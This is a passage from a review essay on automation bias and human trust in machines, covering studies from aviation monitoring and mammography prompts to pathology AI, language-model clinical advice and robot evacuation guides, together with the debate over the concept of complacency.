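Other recent work varies the kind of failure instead of its frequency. Skitka's aid made equal numbers of omissions and wrong recommendations, but designers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, by changing how readily a system gives a warning. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of a bias toward one kind of error in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

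An air traffic control system may have several layers of automation. A lower degree might organise information for the controller, while a higher degree recommends or makes the decision. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) concludes from a simulation that providing both could help when only the higher-degree automation fails, but could do harm when both fail. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar problem, because their autopilot and position checks depended on the same GPS receiver.

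## Explanations of why people defer to machines, 2000 to 2010

By 2000, experiments had shown that people using an automated aid can miss problems they would have caught without it, but they had not shown why. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and the right remedy depends on which one applies. For example, teaching operators about a machine's limits won't help much if they are too busy to check it.

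| Explanation | People should defer less when |
|---|---|
| Limited attention: other tasks leave too little time to monitor the machine | they have fewer other tasks |
| High expectations: people think machines don't make mistakes | they have seen the machine make one |
| Saving effort: checking is work | checking becomes easier |
| Shifting responsibility: the machine seems to take some of the blame | they have to answer for the result |
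| Reasonable reliance: the machine is usually right and checking has a cost | failures become more common or more costly |

Several of these can be true of the same person.

Limited attention was the explanation with the best experimental support. In a 1993 study, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed many automation failures when they had two other tasks, but few when watching the meters was their only task. Lee and See report that later experiments found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. In another experiment, people who monitored by hand for ten minutes caught substantially more automation failures afterwards.

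A shortage of attention does not explain why busy people neglected the automated task, though, since they could have neglected any of the others instead. They may have thought it needed less attention, or they may have wanted to avoid the work of monitoring it. Monitoring is tiring even when people have nothing else to do. Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people rated tedious monitoring tasks as mentally demanding.

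High expectations of a machine are a worse predictor of who will check it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. In a test where the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4 percent of the failures and low scorers 18.7 percent, although the explanation implies that high scorers would catch fewer. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. Beliefs about a particular machine don't fully explain whether people defer to it either. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system gave users a more accurate idea of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

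The evidence on responsibility is mixed. In 2000 Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, but was actually the same controller. People's trust was more closely related to their decision to delegate when they thought they were delegating to a machine. One interpretation is that they felt fully responsible for what the machine did but shared responsibility with a colleague, in which case delegating to a machine would do little to shift blame.

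Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This fits the idea that people otherwise leave responsibility to the machine. But people who have to answer for a mistake also have more to lose from it, which gives them more reason to check.

### Lee and See's model of trust

Lee and See's 2004 model combines many of these influences. It bases trust on three kinds of information about a machine: its performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). A lorry driver might trust a navigation device because it has found good routes before, because she understands how it calculates them, or because the manufacturer designed it for lorries. Trust based on only one of these tends to be more fragile.

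People can turn information about a machine into trust by working out the odds, putting the machine in a familiar category, or going by their feelings about it. Lee and See think feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences feelings. Perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on the machine. In one study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident in their own knowledge of the roads.

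Reliance in turn affects trust. People can see how well an automatic pump controller works when they turn it on, but learn little about it if they keep controlling the pump by hand. Two people with slightly different first impressions may therefore diverge until one always uses the controller and the other never does. The same loop can produce overtrust, because people may monitor a highly trusted machine less, miss some of its faults and trust it even more.

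In the model, trust also changes slowly. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for three days and rated their trust after each trial. When a pump developed a fault, their trust fell and took time to recover. Lee and Moray later developed an equation that tracked such changes over time and accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in people's reliance on automation.

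The full model is hard to test because a researcher can explain almost any finding afterwards by choosing among factors such as workload, culture, gossip, self-confidence and the design of the display. Some of its narrower claims are easier to test, such as that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

### How often a person should check

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". They argued that nobody can show that an operator checks too little without first working out how often the operator should check. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault. Moray later used the term "eutactic" for monitoring that best balances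 the burden of checking against the chance of a failure.

In the simplest case, checking a machine is worthwhile when the probability of a failure multiplied by the time it would waste exceeds the time the check takes. Suppose an undetected failure wastes 500 minutes and a check takes 1 minute. If the machine fails once in 1,000 uses, skipping the check wastes 0.5 minutes on average, so checking is not worthwhile. If it fails once in 100 uses, skipping the check wastes 5 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. The break-even point is one failure in 500 uses, or one in 250 if a check catches only half of the failures.

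A low detection rate can't by itself show complacency, because never checking a machine can be the better choice. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 uses, each check takes one minute, and each missed failure wastes 500 minutes. Over 10,000 uses, someone who never checks will have a detection rate of zero and lose about 5,000 minutes to about ten failures, while someone who checks every time will spend 10,000 minutes checking.

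The calculation also depends on who loses the time. If the operator loses only 50 of the 500 minutes after a failure and other people lose the rest, a failure rate of 1 in 100 means the operator loses half a minute on average. Skipping the one-minute check then saves the operator time, although the group as a whole loses time. People can therefore check too little without overestimating the machine or being lazy.

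Operators also rarely know the failure rate. To be 95 percent confident that a machine fails less than once in 500 uses, a person would need to see about 1,500 uses in a row without a failure. Someone who stops checking after 50 good results may be right to trust the machine, but has little evidence for that trust. They also won't learn about later failures that only a check would reveal.

A machine's overall reliability can be the wrong figure to use. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 people kept a moving circle on target while a detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each of 100 sites. They could switch to another screen to check drone photographs for a threat, but then they could not see the circle. The detector was 62 to 70 percent reliable.

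| Detector | "Clear" messages | Wrong "Clear" messages | "Danger" messages | Wrong "Danger" messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 percent reliable | 56 | 2 (4 percent) | 44 | 36 (82 percent) |
| 70 percent reliable | 40 | 10 (25 percent) | 60 | 20 (33 percent) |

People with the less reliable detector had less reason to check a "Clear" message, because threats were much rarer in their version of the task. A correct answer about a threat was worth up to 5 points, so checking a "Clear" could gain at most about 0.18 points on average with the 62 percent detector, compared with 1.25 points with the 70 percent detector. Accepting a "Clear" from the less reliable detector without looking at the photographs was often sensible, although Chung and Yang describe accepting the detector's message this way as blindly following it.

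Moray and Inagaki's objection doesn't invalidate all the earlier results. An experimenter can show that one group checks too little, without calculating the ideal rate of checking, if another group does better on one task and no worse on the rest. The variable-reliability group in the 1993 study met that standard.

### The dispute over "complacency"

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers treat as a scientific one. In their view, the term gives behaviour another label instead of breaking it down into things that can be measured. For example, an investigator might write that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that the idea could not be disproved and that people apply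 it to situations it was never meant to cover.

Aerossurance gives examples that support this charge. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified 75 percent of the accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 as involving "complacency and over familiarity". The term was by then applied well beyond people monitoring automation. In a near miss near Doncaster in 2015, a team that had walked back from a work site without incident while trains were running assumed they could do so again after lunch. The team agreed that complacency was a factor. But their assumption already explains what they did, so calling it complacency adds little except blame.

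The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposed in 2012 that investigators instead ask whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. This question is more useful because people who don't see a risk need different help from people who see it and carry on. It works less well for people who haven't decided to take a risk but whose attention drifts from a screen.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, arguing that researchers can measure concepts of this kind through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can use them to make testable predictions. Their reply is convincing for trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness, the three concepts they mainly defended. The questionnaires and experiments on trust, for instance, measure it separately from the performance it is supposed to explain.

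Complacency is harder to defend as an explanation, because researchers often infer it from the missed failures. The claim that people miss more failures when the automation's reliability is constant is testable, and the 1993 experiment could have contradicted it. But saying that a pilot missed a failure because he was complacent explains little without separate evidence, such as a record of where he was looking. Both sides are partly right, but about different uses of the word.

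### Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, so people look at the automated one less. With automation bias, people may not look at evidence that contradicts the machine's advice, or may look at it without taking it in.

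Their model starts with a tendency to check the machine less, which depends on both the person and the machine. Whether this tendency affects attention depends on the situation, including how much else the person has to do. Checking less usually does no harm because the machine is usually right, and each good result encourages the person to check even less. A failure interrupts this process only if the person notices it.

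Inattention explains more than a shortage of time does. The pilots who remembered seeing signs of an engine fire that were never there might have looked at the indicators without absorbing what they showed. If so, telling pilots to look at the indicators would not be enough. But inattention here covers both looking away and looking without noticing, and without a way to distinguish them, the term could become a label for any error. Eye tracking can show whether someone looked, and a memory test can help show whether they took in what they saw. Neither can easily identify a person who understood the conflicting evidence and decided to believe the machine anyway.

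Some of the same findings may be explainable without assuming that people misjudge the machine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of human performance based on a network of simple connected units. The simulation accounts for the basic complacency effect, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator. This fit doesn't show that people work the same way, but it does suggest that researchers can't infer what people believe about the machine from the pattern of missed failures alone.

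### People who abandon the machine

Other research has found the opposite of overtrust. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people chose whether to base a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on human ones. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

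The idea that people expect machines to be perfect can explain both why they overtrust machines and why they stop using them. Someone who thinks a machine never makes mistakes will follow it until the first obvious error, and may then reject it altogether. Lee and See cited a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which such expectations led people to stop using an aid after finding that it made mistakes.

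Failures also change trust more than successes do. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people identify pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, people gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a 100-point scale.

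| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

People's trust in the aid fell further when its bad advice led them to give up a right answer than when they kept that answer. Yang and colleagues consider this irrational, because the advice was equally wrong in both cases. At least 63 of the 75 people gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one at some point, so misplaced reliance and sharp falls in trust occurred in the same experiment.

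The larger effect of failures may be rational. Someone who thinks an aid is right 75 percent of the time should find an error more surprising than a success. Under a standard rule for updating such an estimate, an error should lower it three times as much as a success raises it. The average fall in the table is 2.7 times the average rise. The rule doesn't fit perfectly, because it implies that this ratio should be higher for a more reliable aid, and Yang and colleagues found that reliability had no significant effect on the size of the changes.

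Despite this asymmetry, people can come to trust a reliable machine a great deal. If trust rose by about 1.5 points each time the aid was right and fell by about 4.3 each time it was wrong, it would grow on average whenever the aid was right more than about 74 percent of the time. At the end of the experiment, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70 percent of the time, 74 for the 80 percent aid and 82 for the 90 percent aid.

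### When people follow and when they refuse

People can also favour a machine from the start. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

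This suggests that one reason the findings differ is that people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger but not to themselves. They may be overconfident even when they are no better than the machine. Lee and See cite a 1993 study in which people trusted their own ability more than automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

Whether people defer to a machine also depends on how easily they can see its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's mistakes, and Yang and colleagues told participants after every trial whether their final answer was right. In the monitoring experiments of the 1990s, people could miss a failure and never learn that it had happened. Aversion is therefore more likely when people get clear feedback and can easily use their own judgement instead, and complacency when failures are hard to notice and other tasks need attention.

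In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, students learned from feedback to distrust a chatbot that gave bad advice, but whether they stopped relying on it depended largely on whether they had an answer of their own.

People also differ in how they respond to the same kind of machine. Chung and Yang sorted their 130 participants into three groups by how their trust changed. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust steadily in line with the detector's performance, while the trust of "oscillators" swung widely. "Disbelievers" trusted the detector very little throughout and were the least likely to follow it without checking.

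Chung and Yang could predict a person's group with 70 percent accuracy from seven characteristics, including extraversion, neuroticism and how useful the person expected the technology to be. They measured 28 characteristics, so one or two of the differences may be due to chance. The disbelievers' caution was not always an advantage in this task, because looking at the photographs took time away from tracking and most "Clear" messages were correct.

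## Doctors and computer advice, 2004 to 2026

Doctors spend years learning to make the decisions that computers now help them with, so they usually have their own answer to compare with the computer's. They also have more at stake than students watching gauges, because a patient may go untreated if a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Some of the earliest detailed evidence comes from breast screening, where a program marks places on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might be cancer. A trained reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

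### Prompts that missed the cancer

In a British trial published in 2004, 50 readers examined 180 mammograms twice, once with a program's prompts and once without. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall).

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how mammogram readers respond when the program misses a cancer. An earlier trial had only about 16 such cases, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty of these had cancer, and the program had missed 20 of them, either by marking only the wrong places or by marking nothing.

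Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set with the prompts and recalled 52 percent of the cancers. To find out whether the prompts had misled them or the cancers were hard to see, Alberdi and colleagues showed the same films to 19 other readers without prompts. Those readers recalled 68 percent.

| What the program did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
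|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Even excluding those six, readers with prompts recalled only 33 percent of the cancers on unmarked films, compared with 54 percent for readers without prompts.

The first row of the table suggests that missing prompts did not cause the whole difference. When the program marked the cancer correctly, readers with prompts recalled slightly fewer cancers than readers without them, although that difference was not significant. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women. They may therefore have been more reluctant to recall anyone, and Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The gap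 was 25 points for unmarked films and 9 points for correctly marked cancers, so the missing prompts probably did some harm, but perhaps accounted for less than the full 25 points.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Readers may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or they may notice something doubtful and take the lack of a prompt as reassurance. Readers who did the second would be using the program to diagnose cancer, though its makers designed it only to draw attention to suspicious areas.

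Taking reassurance from an unmarked film could still be sensible, because the program marked most healthy films. In each set of 60 cases in the original trial, the unmarked films came from only one or two women with cancer and 6 to 11 healthy women. In the new set, they came from 9 women with cancer and 18 healthy women, and nobody told the readers that the program had become less reliable. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

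### An average that may hide two effects

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the original trial, in which prompts had seemed to make no difference. They ranked the 50 readers by how well each had distinguished cancers from healthy cases without prompts, and ranked the cancers by how many readers had missed them.

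With prompts, the 44 lower-ranked readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of roughly 32 correct decisions. The six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers, a loss of about 13. Both effects could easily disappear in an average over all readers and cancers.

The loss among the best readers may partly be a statistical artefact. Povyakalo and colleagues chose these six for their high scores without prompts, and people chosen for a high score tend to do worse the next time anyway. The six recalled about 40 percent of the hard cancers without prompts and about 26 percent with them, close to the 29 percent that the other readers recalled without prompts. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely to matter much, but they chose the dividing lines after looking at the data and described the analysis as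 exploratory. The analysis is better evidence that averages can conceal harm than that prompts harm the best readers in particular.

In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the evidence on automation bias across healthcare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites their review for the estimate that doctors abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice at rates of 6 to 11 percent. It also credits a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera with the estimate that wrong advice increases the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

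If the second figure is a relative increase, doctors who would get 30 of 100 cases wrong without advice would get about 38 wrong with bad advice on all 100. The figure excludes cases where the advice is good, so it can't show whether a decision aid does more harm than good.

### False ratings from a pretend AI

Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in a 2023 experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the experimenters had simulated the system. The experimenters made the first 10 suggestions correct to give the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

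| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare accuracy with good and bad suggestions, so they combine the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. The harm alone is the difference between accuracy with a bad suggestion and accuracy with none, which is presumably smaller than the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers.

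Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm in the same cases. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. With so few readers per group, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could have made a large difference.

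These results seem to conflict with Mosier's argument that experience can make a pilot see what usually accompanies a fire warning. But her pilots were responding to an emergency alarm and had little time to doubt it. A radiologist rating a scan in a study has longer to look, and an expert is more likely to have a firm view of the scan.

### Pathologists and a ten-second clock

Rosbach and colleagues tested an actual AI system in pathology, the examination of tissue for disease. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with the AI's predictions on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

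The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With its help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. Everyone worked without the AI first, so familiarity with the task may have contributed to the improvement.

To count harmful deference, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7 percent, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI's prediction to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. Following the AI across the threshold therefore introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, even though the experts' estimates became more accurate on average.

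The 7 percent figure is 38 reversals out of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The chance that an expert gives in to bad advice is therefore higher. If the AI had contradicted a correct expert in 150 of the assessments, for example, 38 reversals would mean that experts gave in about a quarter of the time.

Some of the 38 might also have happened without AI. People's estimates vary from day to day, and someone who first said 27 percent might say 23 percent two weeks later. In the British mammography trial, readers changed their decision on the same case about 28 percent of the time between readings with and without prompts, and Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out that these changes were random. A group that made its second estimates without AI would have shown how many reversals to expect by chance.

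Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments each. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but with only 19 cases in each group, the difference of about 8 points has a standard error of about 6. They have better evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a significant difference.

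Rosbach and colleagues call this pull towards the AI "anchoring", meaning that people give too much weight to information they have seen. But they also cite work suggesting that moving about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational, so a weight near 0.5 doesn't show overtrust by itself. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which is an advantage only if they resisted its bad predictions more than its good ones.

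### Labels that predicted nothing

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice from their own results that an AI was wrong. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors, with 105 in one experiment and 118 in another after exclusions. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

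The patients' labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct answer |
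|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The doctors acted on the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. When the drug worked, they therefore withheld it from many people it would have helped. How reliable they thought the AI was did not predict how often they gave the drug, much as the army aviators' answers to trust questionnaires had not predicted their use of automation.

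Part of the problem had little to do with AI, however. The doctors' ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The doctors seem to have judged the drug mostly by how often people got better after taking it, without accounting for those who would have recovered anyway. A doctor who treated 89 percent of 30 patients left only about three untreated, too few to tell how often people recover without the drug. The effect of the labels is the difference between the two columns, about 20 points in each experiment.

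It is also unclear whether the labels worked because they came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among ordinary internet users, in a version of the study that did not stress AI. The study of doctors did not include a group who received the labels from a colleague or a printed guideline. The doctors had no medical history, test results or other evidence, and nobody warned them that the classification was untested. In an ordinary clinic, a doctor who assumes that a classification system has been validated in some way is usually right.

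### Advice from language models

Bioengineer.org's *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which hospital specialists in internal medicine read consultation advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human specialist. They rated the advice equally highly in both cases and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate. This counts against the idea that doctors defer to machines more than to people, but whether they were right to follow the advice depends on how good it was.

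Other studies looked at what happens when the model is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues found that physicians made harmful decisions about half the time with a deliberately harmful model and 2 percent of the time with a sound one.

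Medical training seems to offer some protection against persuasive mistakes. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a study led by Orson Xu had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, use an AI tool that explained its answers about skin conditions. Its wrong answers still influenced people with clinical training, but much less than they influenced those without it.

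Doctors may also have a reason other than trust to follow AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who is fairly sure the AI is wrong may therefore still hesitate to overrule it. This resembles the idea that people use machines to shift responsibility, but here the doctor may be correctly predicting whom a court would blame.

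### More cancers found with AI

The evidence looks much better for AI when researchers count all patients instead of only the cases where it fails. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

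Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, were 12 percent less common with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, adds that the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

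Most of the additional cancers behind the gain in sensitivity would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it (6.4 compared with 5.0), but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Finding the additional cancers early may save lives, or some may never have needed treatment. The expert panel favours the first possibility, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

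This result is consistent with the experiments in which doctors followed bad advice, because an aid can improve the total while still causing some errors, as in the earlier example with 100 cases. A difference of 1.4 per 1,000 is 140 cancers per 100,000 women. AI could have produced it either by helping radiologists find 140 more cancers and never misleading them, or by helping them find 200 more and leading them to dismiss 60 that they would otherwise have caught. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because each woman had only one kind of screening and nobody knows what the other would have found.

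The trial also tested a whole way of organising screening, so some of the benefit may have come from giving the riskiest mammograms two readers. This would help even if the AI's marks sometimes misled individual radiologists. A radiologist reading a mammogram alone may be able to infer that the AI rated it less risky, which resembles the situation of Alberdi's readers with an unmarked film.

Some screening programmes avoid this by hiding the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's assessment. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This method worked better than conventional reading. The two radiologists could not defer to the AI, although doctors at the meeting might.

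### Errors in experiments and in practice

Most experiments on deference contain far more machine errors than a doctor would see at work. The program missed 20 of the 30 cancers in Alberdi's set, 12 of the last 40 suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong, and the labels in the Vinas experiments were worthless for every patient.

In a comparison of versions, the breast-screening AI used in the Swedish trial gave its top score of 10 to 87.1 percent of cancers found at screening and 45.0 percent of interval cancers. At the cancer rates in the trial's ordinary screening group, a rough estimate is that about 1.6 women in every 1,000, or one in 600, would have cancer but a score below 10. This overstates how often the AI misleads anyone, since a score of 9 is not an all-clear and some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening.

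Experimenters plant errors with good reason: if errors occurred in one mammogram in 600, a radiologist would have to read about 12,000 to encounter 20. But the resulting accuracy figures can't be applied to a clinic. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists would average about 62 percent correct over the last 40 mammograms, because 30 percent of the AI's suggestions were wrong. If they responded the same way to an AI that was wrong 1 percent of the time, they would average about 79 percent.

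Planting errors can also make a reasonable habit look foolish, as may have happened with Alberdi's readers and their unmarked films. Dratsch and colleagues likewise gave radiologists a reason to trust the system by starting with ten correct suggestions. Both experiments show what doctors do when a system suddenly becomes much worse without warning. That can happen, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner that the AI handles badly, but it is not typical.

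Deference may be just as much of a problem in practice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that people are less likely to catch an aid's errors when the aid is more accurate. Frequent errors in an experiment may put doctors on their guard, so they might accept an even larger share of the rare errors they meet at work. *The message matters* reports that people searching for cancers miss more of them when a prompt fails than when they have no prompt. A more accurate AI can reduce the total number of mistakes even if doctors catch a smaller share of the errors it still makes.

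*Black Box Warning* describes a study of real patients whom computers had wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from their electrocardiograms. Clinicians caught most of the errors but accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases. In 10 percent of the cases, the error led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

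## People who follow faulty robots, 2012 to 2026

A clinician may have no easy way to tell that a computer has misread a heart trace. It is much easier to notice that a robot has gone round in circles on the way to a meeting room, so people who keep following it seem to have less excuse.

Engineers became interested in robot guides because people tend to leave a burning building by the door they came in through, which can create deadly crushes. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner gives the example of the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. A robot could save lives by directing part of a crowd to another exit, if people followed it.

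Early evidence suggested that people would follow a robot only while it seemed competent. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had 15 volunteers escape from a simulated shopping mall seven times, six times with a robot. Everyone followed the robot at least twice and five followed it every time, but four complained that it lost their trust when it passed a marked exit to reach one further away.

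### One mistake in a virtual maze

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited 106 people online for one experiment and 129 for another. Each person had to find the way out of two simulated office mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. In the first maze, the robot went straight to the exit, took a roundabout route to it, or stopped in a corner far from it. The robot performed the same way in the second maze, but participants did not know beforehand that it would.

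In the first experiment, people could lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the second, the experimenters asked people to act as they would in a real emergency and gave them 60 seconds to get out and "survive". The table covers people who had used the robot in the first maze.

| Version | Robot in the first maze | Used it again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | Efficient | 83% | 80% |
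| Cash bonus | Faulty | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency | Efficient | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency | Faulty | about 50% | about 35% |

In the emergency version, a single failure cut later use of the robot roughly in half. It made no difference whether the robot had wandered or had stopped in the wrong place. In the bonus version, people reported a similar loss of trust but mostly used the robot again. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a small bonus is a poor substitute for danger, since only about half the participants ranked money as their main motive.

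Even in the emergency version, half of the people went back to a robot that had failed them. They had been told in the instructions that people with a bad robot typically did not survive, while about half of those without a robot did, so their chances were better without it. But at least 13 of the 31 people who used a faulty robot again wrote that they were curious, so some were not relying on the robot in the ordinary sense.

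The experiments also left out the failures that people were slowest to recognise. In a pilot test, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes before realising anything was wrong. The researchers dropped this version because it took too long.

### Apologies and promises

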